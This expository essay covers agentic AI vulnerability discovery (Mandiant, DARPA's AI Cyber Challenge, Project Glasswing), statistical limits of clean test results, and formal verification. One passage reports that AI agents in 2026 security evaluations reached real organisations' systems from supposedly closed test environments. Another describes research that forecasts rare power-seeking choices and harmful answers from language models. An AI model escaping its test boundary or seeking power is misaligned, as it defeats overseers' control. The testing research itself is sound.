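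Mandiant, a security consultancy owned by Google, describes its system step by step in *Staying Ahead of Adversarial AI Through Agentic Source Code Review* (Google Cloud, 2026). The system is a harness, meaning ordinary software that decides when each agent runs and what information it gets.

An agent first works out what the target software is for, reads its documentation and marks folders to skip, such as those containing tests. Other agents study particular areas, such as how users log in, and another combines their notes into a threat model. A consultant checks the threat model before the analysis continues, because every later stage relies on it. For the shop's website, the model should record that customers choose the refund amounts and that only employees can edit order dates.

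Agents running on a small, fast model then go through every file in scope and list the entry points, the places where outside input enters the program, such as the refund form. The harness gives each entry point to another agent, which collects the code that affects it. The agent may have to search for this code, since the check on who may request a refund could be several files away from the form.

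Two kinds of agent propose faults. One examines who can reach the entry point, and might propose that a customer can request a refund on someone else's order. The other follows the input through the program to check whether it reaches an operation where it could do harm, such as a database command. Mandiant wants the agents to propose many faults at this stage, with little self-criticism, and uses an adjustable confidence filter to keep the number manageable.

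Several validation agents then assess each hypothesis. Mandiant runs them at a high temperature, which makes their choices more random, so that they consider a wider range of possibilities. A final agent reads their verdicts and decides whether to keep the hypothesis.

In this design, the program runs only after all these stages, when a consultant tries to reproduce each attack and discards any finding that fails. Until then, "confirmed" means only that several agents have judged the finding plausible. Agents built on the same model may share a misunderstanding, just as separately written programs can share errors.

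Over ten months, the harness produced tens of thousands of findings. Mandiant does not report what share of them failed the consultants' tests, so the number of real vulnerabilities is unknown. During one investigation into stolen source code, the harness took two days to find more than 100 critical vulnerabilities that Mandiant describes as true positives. Its findings in public software have led to 12 CVEs, and about a dozen more flaws are being disclosed. Mandiant also built its own flawed programs to grade the harness, because a model may have memorized the answers to public test sets, but the company published no scores.

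### What running the code adds

Code suits this method because a wrong hypothesis is easy to rule out. An agent can start a fresh copy of the refund program, try two requests, check the total and delete the copy. To test a theory about the help desk, a red-team member has to make a real phone call, and the employee may be more suspicious of the next caller.

In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, seven teams' systems searched open-source software for about 143 hours without human help. To score for finding a vulnerability, a system had to submit an input that triggered it, but it could score for a patch without such an input. The systems also received 13 bug reports, five of them false, and could judge each one valid or invalid.

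*SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that two teams relying mainly on a language model's judgement got 10 and 9 of the 13 reports right. Three other teams mostly accepted a report only if it matched a flaw they had already triggered. They submitted 16 verdicts, and 14 were right. But they never declared a report invalid, because failing to trigger a flaw does not prove it isn't there.

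Discarding a hypothesis takes little effort, but it is sometimes a mistake. One planted flaw caused a crash only when the program ran a second time, so systems that tried each input once discarded correct findings.

### Results of the AI Cyber Challenge

The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43. Those 43 are 68% of the vulnerabilities planted and 80% of those found, though DARPA describes them as 68% of those identified. Earlier reports, such as one by CyberScoop, give 77% found and 61% patched because the organisers first counted 70 planted vulnerabilities.

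The systems also found vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost of one success of any kind, including a correct verdict on a bug report. The slides put total spending on computing and language models at $359,000. That is about $5,000 for each of the 54 planted and 18 real vulnerabilities, including the cost of the patches and of several teams finding the same flaw.

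Reliability affected the scores as much as skill did. The systems in second and third place stopped working partway through the final. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

### Faults that fuzzing missed

Developers of these agents often claim that the agents find faults that years of fuzzing and expert review missed. The best-known examples come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. The company gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. At the launch, Anthropic reported that the model had found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A flaw's age shows that people overlooked it, but not that a fuzzer had a realistic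 chance of finding it.

The AI Cyber Challenge allows a more direct comparison. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on each target that contained a planted vulnerability, using 16 processor cores for up to six hours, and repeated this three times. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities (30 of 40 in C and 4 of 23 in Java). The competing systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to language models, partly because one team that added only language models to standard fuzzing found several of the 22.

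One of the 22 was in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data. Triggering it required a message in which each field includes its type and length. Random changes usually make those lengths wrong. The program also reached the faulty code through a function pointer, a stored address that determines which function runs, so the path to it was hard to see in the source. A language model can work out the format from the code and write a script that produces a valid message.

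This case supports the claim that agents can get past barriers that stop a fuzzer. It is much weaker evidence about how agents compare with years of fuzzing, because the flaw was new and the fuzzer had at most three six-hour runs. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' fuzzer, the competing systems also had information about which code had just changed, as they did for 15 of the 22 vulnerabilities.

A real flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices, gives a different reason to believe the claim. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, so that a fake bank site would look legitimate. The library's developers have since fixed the flaw. Accepting a forged certificate need not crash anything, so a fuzzer that detects only crashes could miss the flaw however long it ran. But many other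 flaws in Anthropic's published list are memory errors, which a sanitizer can detect once an input reaches them.

How much an agent finds also depends on the software. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In cURL, Mythos Preview reported only five findings, according to an account by lead developer Daniel Stenberg that is summarised in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Three were false alarms, one was a bug with no effect on security, and one was a real vulnerability. Five findings are too few to estimate an error rate, but they suggest that little was left to find in cURL, which is much smaller than Firefox and has many fuzz targets of its own.

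### Counting the findings

Headline figures for Project Glasswing range from a few hundred vulnerabilities to tens of thousands, but they measure different things. The table shows the figures that Anthropic (2026) published on its disclosure dashboard for open-source software on 2 November 2026, with definitions from Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

| Stage | Findings | What the number includes |
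|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or hypothesis, before any human check |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Real bugs, including duplicates and bugs that maintainers will not fix |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 reported after review and 3,225 sent directly, without that check |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports to which maintainers have replied |
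| Patched | 629 | Fixes released, whether or not users have installed them |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they had reviewed only a sixth of the candidates. Anthropic gives priority to findings that look severe, so the rate may differ for the rest. A confirmed bug may also be of little use to an attacker, for example if it sits in code that outside input rarely reaches.

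As of May, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of the 23,019 candidates as high or critical in severity. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real, of which 1,094 were severe (62.4% of those checked). Anthropic multiplied this share by 6,202 to estimate that the model had found nearly 3,900 severe vulnerabilities. The estimate assumes that the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones.

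Maintainers' lower severity ratings are another reason for caution. Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, looked at findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers may underrate flaws in their own software, but they also know better which parts an attacker can reach.

Garrity also found that the dashboard counted 421 patched findings, while Anthropic's more detailed ledger showed only 202 as fixed. Because the ledger listed more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones, Garrity doubted the rate of confirmed findings. That inference is weak, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and relists the finding. Duplicates are a real problem, however, and in November Anthropic lowered three of its totals, mainly because many findings it had reported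 were copies of others.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected to the May figures because maintainers had patched so few of the flaws and Anthropic withheld the details. Anthropic partly addresses the second objection with the ledger, where it publishes a hash for each finding, a short code computed from the full report. Once the details are public, anyone can recompute the code and check that the report has not changed. Until then, outsiders have to trust Anthropic and the firms it pays.

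Google Threat Intelligence Group compared vulnerabilities that AI probably discovered with all others. Half of the AI-found flaws could let an attacker run their own code on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of the others, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Google rated 39% of the AI-found flaws as low risk, compared with 69% of the others. The researchers think the main reason for the difference is that people direct AI agents at sensitive software, so the figures do not show that AI is better at finding serious flaws. Public records have no standard label for AI discoveries, so Google's figures miss many of them.

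### Who repairs the software

Before agents improved, maintainers lost a lot of time to their mistakes. Mozilla recalls in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* that most AI-generated security reports to open-source projects had recently been "unwanted slop". Anyone could prompt a model to produce a plausible report for almost nothing, but a maintainer needed time to show that it was wrong. Senders who run the code before submitting a report take on some of this work themselves.

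Accurate reports create a different burden, because maintainers have to fix the bugs. A severe bug found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Openwall (2026) recorded that maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported vulnerabilities, or 6%, by 22 May. By November the share had doubled to 12%, but the number still unpatched had grown from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Some of these reports were recent, and developers usually get 90 days before the details become public.

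Companies that repair their own code move faster than open-source maintainers, who are often volunteers and have to coordinate a fix with the people who reported the flaw. Anthropic says customers of its Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. For open-source projects, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to seek agreement on a sustainable pace before sending many findings to one project, and to include a proposed patch when its tools produce one.

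A proposed patch still needs careful checking. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI agents the planted vulnerabilities and inputs that triggered them, then reviewed by hand the patches that passed every automatic test. They judged 20 of one agent's 53 patches wrong, and 26 of the other's 57. Some patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did in ways the tests did not cover. In the refund program, an agent could stop the overpayment by refusing any second refund on an order. The program would then pay only 60 on two requests of 60, but it would also refuse another 20 to a customer who had received 30, even though the shop's policy allows it.

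The competing systems also varied widely in how often their patches were correct. The top two teams had success rates of 83.8% and 79.2%, while two others had rates of 31.7% and 23.3%. The more accurate teams tended to test a patch against several triggering inputs, fuzz the patched program, or have a model criticise the patch.

Delay matters because attackers can use published findings too. In February 2026, BeyondTrust disclosed a flaw in its remote-access software that an AI agent had discovered. Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within a week. Google observed attacks on only about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. But monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 to 10,740 over that period, and Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to turn patches and public announcements into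 working attacks more quickly.

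## What can be concluded when a search finds nothing

Mythos Preview found only one real vulnerability in cURL, which suggests that few remain, but a weak search would also have found little. A tester who finds no failure has to know how the search selected its inputs and which failures it could detect before concluding that failure is unlikely. This inference is easiest when the inputs are independent random trials.

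### The rule of three

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance that n trials all pass is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a clean run of n trials would therefore happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and the formula the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes the rule as very accurate for large n.

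The same rule applies to surgery. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without complications can rule out only a complication rate above about 5%.

If the shop's chatbot handles 3,000 test conversations without approving a wrong refund, the upper bound on its rate of wrong refunds is 0.1%. At a million conversations a day, that allows 1,000 wrong refunds a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but this test can't establish that. To lower the bound to one wrong refund a day, the shop would need 3 million test conversations without a wrong refund.

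The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 3,000 conversations are rewordings of 30 questions, and the chatbot treats all versions of a question alike, the shop has in effect run only 30 trials and the bound is about 10%. If the oracle, here the person checking the conversations, notices only half of the wrong refunds, the bound doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

Finally, the test inputs have to come from the same mix as the real ones. The faulty refund program would pass 3,000 orders with one refund each, and the bound of 0.1% would be correct for such orders but would not apply to customers who ask for two refunds.

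### Counting behaviours seen once

The rule of three uses only the number of clean trials. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, uses more of what a fuzzer records by treating testing like a biologist's survey of a forest. Each input is an animal, and its species is whatever behaviour the tester chooses to record, such as the path the input takes through the program. Biologists who keep catching species they haven't caught before know that many remain uncaught, and ecologists have spent decades developing ways to estimate how many. One such estimate, which Böhme cites, is that Earth has 8.7 million species, of which biologists have discovered only 14%.

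The basic tool is the Good–Turing estimator, which estimates the probability that the next input will show a new behaviour. Alan Turing and I. J. Good invented it while breaking German naval codes, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. The estimate is the number of behaviours seen exactly once, called singletons, divided by the number of inputs. With 20 singletons in 10,000 inputs, it is 0.2%.

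To see why this works, imagine that any one of the 10,000 inputs had come last. It would have shown something new only if none of the other 9,999 had shown the same behaviour, that is, if its behaviour is a singleton. This is true of 20 of the 10,000 inputs. If the next input comes from the same source, its chance of showing something new should also be about 20 in 10,000.

Böhme uses this figure as an upper limit on residual risk, the chance of failure that remains after testing has stopped finding failures. A failure that nobody has seen yet would be a new behaviour, so it can't be more likely than new behaviour in general. For failures that the oracle recognises, the rule of three gives a smaller upper limit in this example, 0.03% after 10,000 clean inputs. The advantage of the Good–Turing estimate is that it shows whether the search is still finding anything new.

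The limit holds only if the fuzzer would count a failure as a new behaviour. In the faulty refund program, two refunds of 60 run the same code as two refunds of 10. A fuzzer that records only which code runs would soon run out of singletons and estimate a residual risk close to zero, even though about half of its random pairs of refunds would overpay.

### Too high and too low

An input usually runs many blocks of code, and the first input to reach a new part of the program makes every block it runs there a singleton. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an invented example in which the hundredth input takes a long, rarely used path. The number of singletons jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimated probability becomes 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the inputs that run at least one singleton. The example has three such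 inputs out of 100, which gives an estimate of 3%.

They tested this on eight widely used programs, with 20 runs of each. To check the estimates, they let the fuzzer continue for as long again and counted how many of the additional inputs reached new code. The table shows single runs on two of the programs. A good estimate should be close to the value in the last column.

| Program and time | Singleton blocks | Inputs containing one | Later inputs that reached new code |
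|---|---|---|---|
| Freetype2, 1 minute | 183 | 71 | 68 |
| Freetype2, 1 hour | 200 | 57 | 61 |
| Freetype2, 24 hours | 425 | 59 | 58 |
| Libpng, 1 minute | 59 | 44 | 27 |
| Libpng, 6 hours | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Libpng, 24 hours | 6 | 6 | 3 |

For Freetype2, counting inputs is very accurate, while counting blocks overestimates the chance of a discovery several times over. For Libpng, both methods end up with the same small estimates, which are too high. Across all eight programs, the median error of the new method was a fifth of the old one's. An estimate that is too high is safe but prolongs testing. A tester who stopped once the estimate fell below a set threshold would waste about seven times as much time with the old method.

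Lee and Böhme got these results with the fuzzer's coverage feedback switched off. With feedback, the estimate of residual risk tends to be too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. Suppose a fault is triggered only when the input contains a particular four-byte constant. A random input almost never triggers it, but once the fuzzer has saved an input with three correct bytes, a random change to the fourth has one chance in 256 of doing so. The estimate still counts the millions of earlier inputs, generated when the fault was practically out of reach, and so understates the current risk. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias.

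They proposed two corrections. One counts singletons only among the inputs generated since the fuzzer last added a seed. The other makes a separate estimate for each seed and averages them, giving more weight to seeds that the fuzzer picks more often. The second did better in their experiments because the first sometimes still gave estimates that were too low. Lee and Böhme combined the second with their own way of counting and reduced the error by up to a factor of ten. It is less clear how much the bias matters in practice. In his 2018 study, Böhme ran AFL on six programs for a total of 8.2 months of machine time and found the uncorrected estimates reasonably accurate, especially in long runs.

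### The cost of the next discovery

A tester whose fuzzer has stopped finding bugs could also buy more machines. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, tested this on almost 300 open-source programs, with two fuzzers and more than four years of processor time. They found that each additional vulnerability requires multiplying the number of machines, so a tester who wants to keep finding new ones at a steady rate needs exponentially more machines.

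The results for larger clusters come from dividing the times in recorded runs, not from running the clusters, so six hours on one machine stood for 45 minutes on eight. This assumes that machines share every discovery instantly, which makes the results optimistic. In a set of 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability, the number of vulnerabilities found grew by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of machines. A straight line accounted for more than 97% of the variation.

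Finding the same vulnerabilities faster takes much less additional computing power than finding new ones. In less than a minute, 512 machines found what one machine finds in 5 hours and 40 minutes.

This law holds because a program usually has a few behaviours that are easy to trigger and many that are rare. Suppose a program has a long list of faults, and random inputs trigger the first with probability 1/2, the second with 1/4, the third with 1/8 and so on. A thousand inputs will find about ten of them, a million about twenty and a billion about thirty. The law would not hold if all the faults were equally hard to find, or if only one were left.

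It also did not hold everywhere. For half of the six programs tested with AFL, repeatedly doubling the machines did not bring a steady number of new seeds. In one of these, the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more in 45 minutes than eight did. In libxml2, coverage suddenly began to grow faster. Runs of three months showed two separate phases of steady growth, so extrapolating from the first would have underestimated later coverage.

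Böhme and Falk describe what the law could mean for a defender. Suppose Google finds nothing in a month with 25,000 machines, then uses 2.5 million and finds five critical bugs. After Google fixes these, an attacker using the same fuzzer on 250 million machines should find five more at most. Google's failure to find bugs in the first search was therefore no sign that the software was free of critical ones, but the attacker would need a hundred times as many machines as Google to find the next few.

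### Coverage as a predictor

Many testers judge a search by its coverage instead. Low coverage shows that a search could have missed faults, because no test can reveal a fault in code that it doesn't run. It is less clear that a search with high coverage would have found the faults that exist. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, noticed that many earlier studies had used small programs, and that some had ignored the number of tests. A larger set of tests usually covers more code and finds more faults, so coverage and the number of faults found can rise together even if higher coverage doesn't itself help to find faults.

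*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* found a moderate to high correlation between a test suite's coverage and its effectiveness when suite size was ignored, according to a 2021 summary on the website It Will Never Work in Theory. Among suites of the same size, the correlation typically dropped to low or moderate.

*Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage for Measuring Test Suite Effectiveness?* (2015), a reply by a researcher in mutation analysis, stresses the first of these results, that raw coverage correlates closely with the share of small artificial faults (mutants) that the tests detect. Which result matters more depends on the question being asked. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) points out that developers seldom compare several sets of tests for one program; they have one set and want to know if it is good enough. Across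 a large number of real projects, the share of statements run was the best predictor of mutants detected, better than the share of branches or paths.

Coverage can therefore help a developer recognise a poor set of tests, but it is a weak reason to prefer one of two equally large sets, and even weaker evidence that a well-tested program has no faults left. Adding Csmith's random programs to the GCC and Clang test suites barely raised their coverage, yet Csmith exposed hundreds of compiler bugs.

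### Forecasting rare model behaviours

A language model can give different answers to the same request, so one harmless answer doesn't show that the request is harmless. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this variation to learn more from a test that finds no failures. Most of them work at Anthropic, and they tested the company's own models. For each request, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A request that the model refuses in every test can still have an elicitation probability of one in a million.

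The method then estimates the probability for the worst request in a much larger collection. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 requests. One in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent shrank by a third, from 6 to 4, for requests ten times rarer. The method assumes that it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in rarity, so it is 2.67 for one request in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests should then produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the worst request in the test.

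Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores. They plot each one against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, fit a straight line and extend it. They expect a line because of extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is approximately straight.

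In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of one particular harmful sentence among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, but 72% were within a factor of ten. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

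A factor of 50 matters less than it sounds because many of these probabilities were tiny. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a telling keyword. The forecasts were off by 17 percentage points on average. In 75% of cases, they were right about whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

The team also tested for misaligned actions, such as a model choosing an option that gives it more power. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave the model multiple-choice questions. When no instructions in the sample had made the bad option the more likely choice, the forecasts were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the simpler method. A model may act differently in open-ended work than its answers to such questions suggest.

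Requests that are each very unlikely to get a harmful answer can still be dangerous in large numbers. If a million people each send a request with an elicitation probability of one in a million, the chance that at least one gets the harmful answer is 63%.

The forecasts depend on only ten scores, so an unusual sample can make them inaccurate. The largest collections in the experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the samples. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to billions of requests, but they could not check this because measuring the right answer at that scale is impractical.

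### An attacker does not choose at random

All these methods estimate how often failures occur among inputs from a particular source, but an attacker needs only one input that works and can use it every time. Suppose the refund program has a hidden fault that pays double when a customer requests exactly 73.41. On an order of 100, random amounts in cents would hit this fault about once in 10,000 requests, so 3,000 random tests would miss it about 74% of the time. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, which is correct because the true rate is 0.01%. But a customer who learned the amount from the code or from a friend would succeed on every order.

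Some of the estimates allow for a limited kind of attacker. Böhme and Falk's law covers one who runs the same fuzzer on more machines. Jones and colleagues forecast the worst request instead of the average one, which covers an attacker who tries thousands of requests from the same source and keeps the best. Neither covers an attacker with a better method. In response to Böhme and Falk, a security researcher objected that better mutations and feedback can reduce the effort of finding a bug by orders of magnitude. In the AI Cyber Challenge, systems with language models found 22 planted vulnerabilities that an ordinary fuzzer had missed.

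Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their requests to the model. Their method also assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in use. A tester can instead search directly for the worst input, as an attacker would. Jones and colleagues warn that such a search may find failures too rare to matter, and may miss others because it varies the wrong part of the input. If it finds nothing, the tester again has to judge how good the search was.

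### Measuring the search itself

One way to judge what a clean result means is to plant faults and count how many the search detects. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the competing systems together found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities, or six out of seven. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a program contains a particular kind of fault. If a search that detects six out of seven such faults finds nothing, that probability falls to 12.5%. The ordinary fuzzer found only 4 of the 23 planted vulnerabilities in Java programs. With that detection rate, the probability after a clean run would still be 45%.

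Known vulnerabilities can also be used to test how well a search finds flaws. In Böhme and Falk's set of 25 programs, the fuzzer never found the known vulnerabilities in HarfBuzz and Little CMS, despite 20 runs of up to six hours each. A clean result from the same setup would therefore have been almost no evidence that those two vulnerabilities were absent.

This reasoning holds only if the planted faults are about as hard to find as the real ones. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to assess how well a set of test goals, such as detecting particular mutants, represents a given real fault. But their method requires an example of the real fault, which nobody has for an attack that nobody has thought of. If the shop plants only faults in the refund amounts, the result won't show whether its testers would notice a way to change an order's date.

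Capture–recapture estimates how many faults remain by comparing two independent searches. Biologists use it to count animals by marking the ones they catch and checking how many marked animals appear in a second catch. If one team finds 20 faults and another finds 15, with 10 found by both, the second team has found half of the first team's faults. Its 15 faults are therefore probably about half of the total, which would be about 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain.

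The estimate is too low when some faults are much easier to find than others. Suppose a program has 20 faults that every team finds and 80 that each team has a one-in-ten chance of finding. Two teams will each find about 28 faults, and about 21 of these will be the same, so the formula gives a total of about 38 instead of 100. The estimate is also too low when the teams have learned the same techniques. If both teams find nothing, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no answer.

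A company can also offer a bounty, a payment to anyone who reports a vulnerability. This answers the objection about attackers most directly, because the searchers choose their own methods. An unclaimed bounty is evidence of safety only if enough skilled people have looked, trust the company to pay, and would earn more by reporting a fault than by using or selling it. If the shop offered 500 for a way to get too much money back, a customer who could request a full refund every day for 31 days could make 3,000 on a single order by keeping quiet. The shop also wouldn't know how many people had tried and failed, so it would have no n for the rule of three.

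## Do these methods need a well-defined state space?

A bounty hunter can find a fault in the shop's refunds even if nobody has ever described the shop's states. This is awkward for a common claim about fuzzing, formal verification and red-teaming, which is that they work only on systems with a well-defined state space. If that were true, the methods would suit the refund program but not a chatbot, a law or a staff policy. The claim runs together five different requirements:

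1. Someone can generate inputs or actions for the system.
2. Someone can repeat a run from a known starting state.
3. The tester can tell whether two behaviours count as the same.
4. An oracle or specification separates correct behaviour from failure.
5. The system's rules and boundary stay the same from the test until someone relies on the result.

The refund program meets all five, but few tests need all of them. It depends on what the tester wants to conclude.

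| Conclusion | Generated inputs or actions | Repeatable runs | Same or different | Oracle or specification | Fixed rules and boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing: this input makes the program fail | Yes | Only to confirm and repair | No | Yes, but a crash will do | No |
| Fuzzing: few new behaviours are left to find | Yes, from one source | Comparable runs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fuzzing: the failure rate is below 3/n | Yes, in the mix expected in use | Independent runs | No | Yes | Yes |
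| Verification: no sequence of actions in the model breaks the rule | Yes, every possible one | Known initial states, but no runs | For a state search, but not for an invariant proof | Yes, in a formal language | Yes |
| Red-teaming: this attack works | The team invents them | No | No | Yes, but people may judge afterwards | No |

Miller and colleagues found failures with the first fuzzers without having a model of the programs' states. A fuzzer that ignores states can miss the overpayment, but a tester can start searching before working out which states matter.

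Red teams can improve a model's state space by finding what it leaves out. Van Riper's couriers were missing from the computer model of Red's communications, and cash refunds at a branch were missing from the shop's table of actions. Once the red team has reported the cash refunds, an engineer can add a number c to each order's state for cash that the branch has paid but not yet entered. The rule becomes r + c ≤ p, and a model checker will find that a cash refund of 100 followed by a card refund of 100 breaks it.

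### A language model's states

A language model has a well-defined state space, and its states are easier to define than those of most software. The model reads and writes tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list. If the list has 100,000 tokens and the model reads up to 1,000 at a time, there are 100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000 possible inputs of full length. If the model's parameters are fixed, the text so far determines the probability of every possible next token, so the text can serve as the state, and adding a token is a transition.

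Nobody could test 10^5,000 inputs, but ordinary programs can have as many possible states. About two kilobytes of memory is enough, and engineers prove things about programs that use far more. They do this by stating the rule exactly and reasoning about many states together, both of which are hard to do with the shop's chatbot.

It is hard to count a shop chatbot's behaviours by comparing the text of its replies. "I can refund that" and "I can't refund that" are almost identical as text but have opposite meanings. "Your 60 is on its way" and "We've returned the money" share hardly any words but may commit the shop to the same payment.

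How a tester groups replies can determine a statistical result. Suppose a tester runs 3,000 conversations with a shop's chatbot and no two replies have exactly the same wording. If each wording counts as a separate behaviour, every behaviour appears only once, and the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next reply will be new is 3,000/3,000, or 100%. If the tester sorts the same replies into only "refund" and "no refund", and each group has at least two replies, no behaviour appears only once and the estimate is 0%. Neither estimate helps the shop, which needs categories that separate the failures it cares about, including ones it hasn't seen.

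The other difficulty is the oracle. A chatbot might answer a second request for 60 by writing, "Leave it with me, you won't be out of pocket." Two managers could disagree about whether this approves a refund, and a precise description of the tokens wouldn't settle it.

Repeatability is less of a problem, even though the same request can get different replies. A tester with a copy of the model can fix its random choices, or estimate how often a request leads to the failure, as Jones and colleagues did. Tests on people are harder to repeat.

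### Rules and boundaries that change

A failure rate is useful only if the test conditions still hold when someone relies on it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in. If other drivers later get used to such cars and so become more aggressive around them, the record may no longer predict how often the car will fail.

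A successful attack is less fragile. If the shop changes its refund policy next month, the attack will still show that the old policy failed, and the shop can try it on the new one.

The boundary of a system can also be wrong from the start. In 2026, AI agents in several security evaluations reached real organisations' systems from test environments that were supposed to be closed. A state that covers only the test environment leaves out some of what such an agent can affect.

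### What a proof about a program can establish

Of the three methods, formal verification depends most on an exact description of the system, and critics have long questioned what its proofs establish. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, discuss it, use the result and find mistakes. They concluded that proofs about programs cannot earn trust in the same way, because they are so long and dull that hardly anyone will read them.

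The premise about length has held up well, since few people will ever read the whole seL4 proof. But the conclusion follows only if reading is the only way to check a proof. A proof assistant can check a proof without anyone reading it, and the assistant's core can be small enough for many experts to examine. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also pointed out that someone has to turn informal requirements into formal ones, and that this step is informal. Proof assistants do not remove that problem, as the empty theorems in the Lean translation of CompCert showed.

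Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof is about an abstract object such as an algorithm, but a running program is a series of physical events in a machine. Only experience can show whether the machine behaves as described, so no proof can guarantee what a running program will do.

Many computer scientists replied that they had never claimed to prove anything about physical machines. Fetzer's argument is sound, but it applies equally to an engineer's calculations for a bridge. The practical question is how often the machine behaves differently from the model. A fault in a memory chip could make the corrected refund program pay 120, but this should happen far less often than two customers' requests arriving together. CompCert's record under random testing suggests that a proof can predict real behaviour well.

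In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith points out that a proof of correctness shows only that a program agrees with its specification, and that both are based on a model of the world. The proof does not check that model against the world, but the computer acts on the world itself. One of his examples is an American early-warning system in Greenland that reported a missile attack in October 1960 after its radar picked up the rising moon. A proof that the system followed its specification would not have prevented the false alarm if that specification left out the moon.

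Engineers can reduce this gap by testing the model against observations, making it deliberately cautious, or watching for events it rules out. All of these depend on evidence about the world, so Smith's conclusion that the proof alone is not enough still stands. The proof is still useful, because if the shop has proved its refund program correct and still loses money, it can look for the cause in its assumptions, such as those about the cash book or the card company.

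### Where verified systems fail

Bugs in verified systems tend to appear where we would expect from these arguments. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues read and tested the code of three verified distributed systems, in which several computers work together, for example to keep copies of the same data consistent. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

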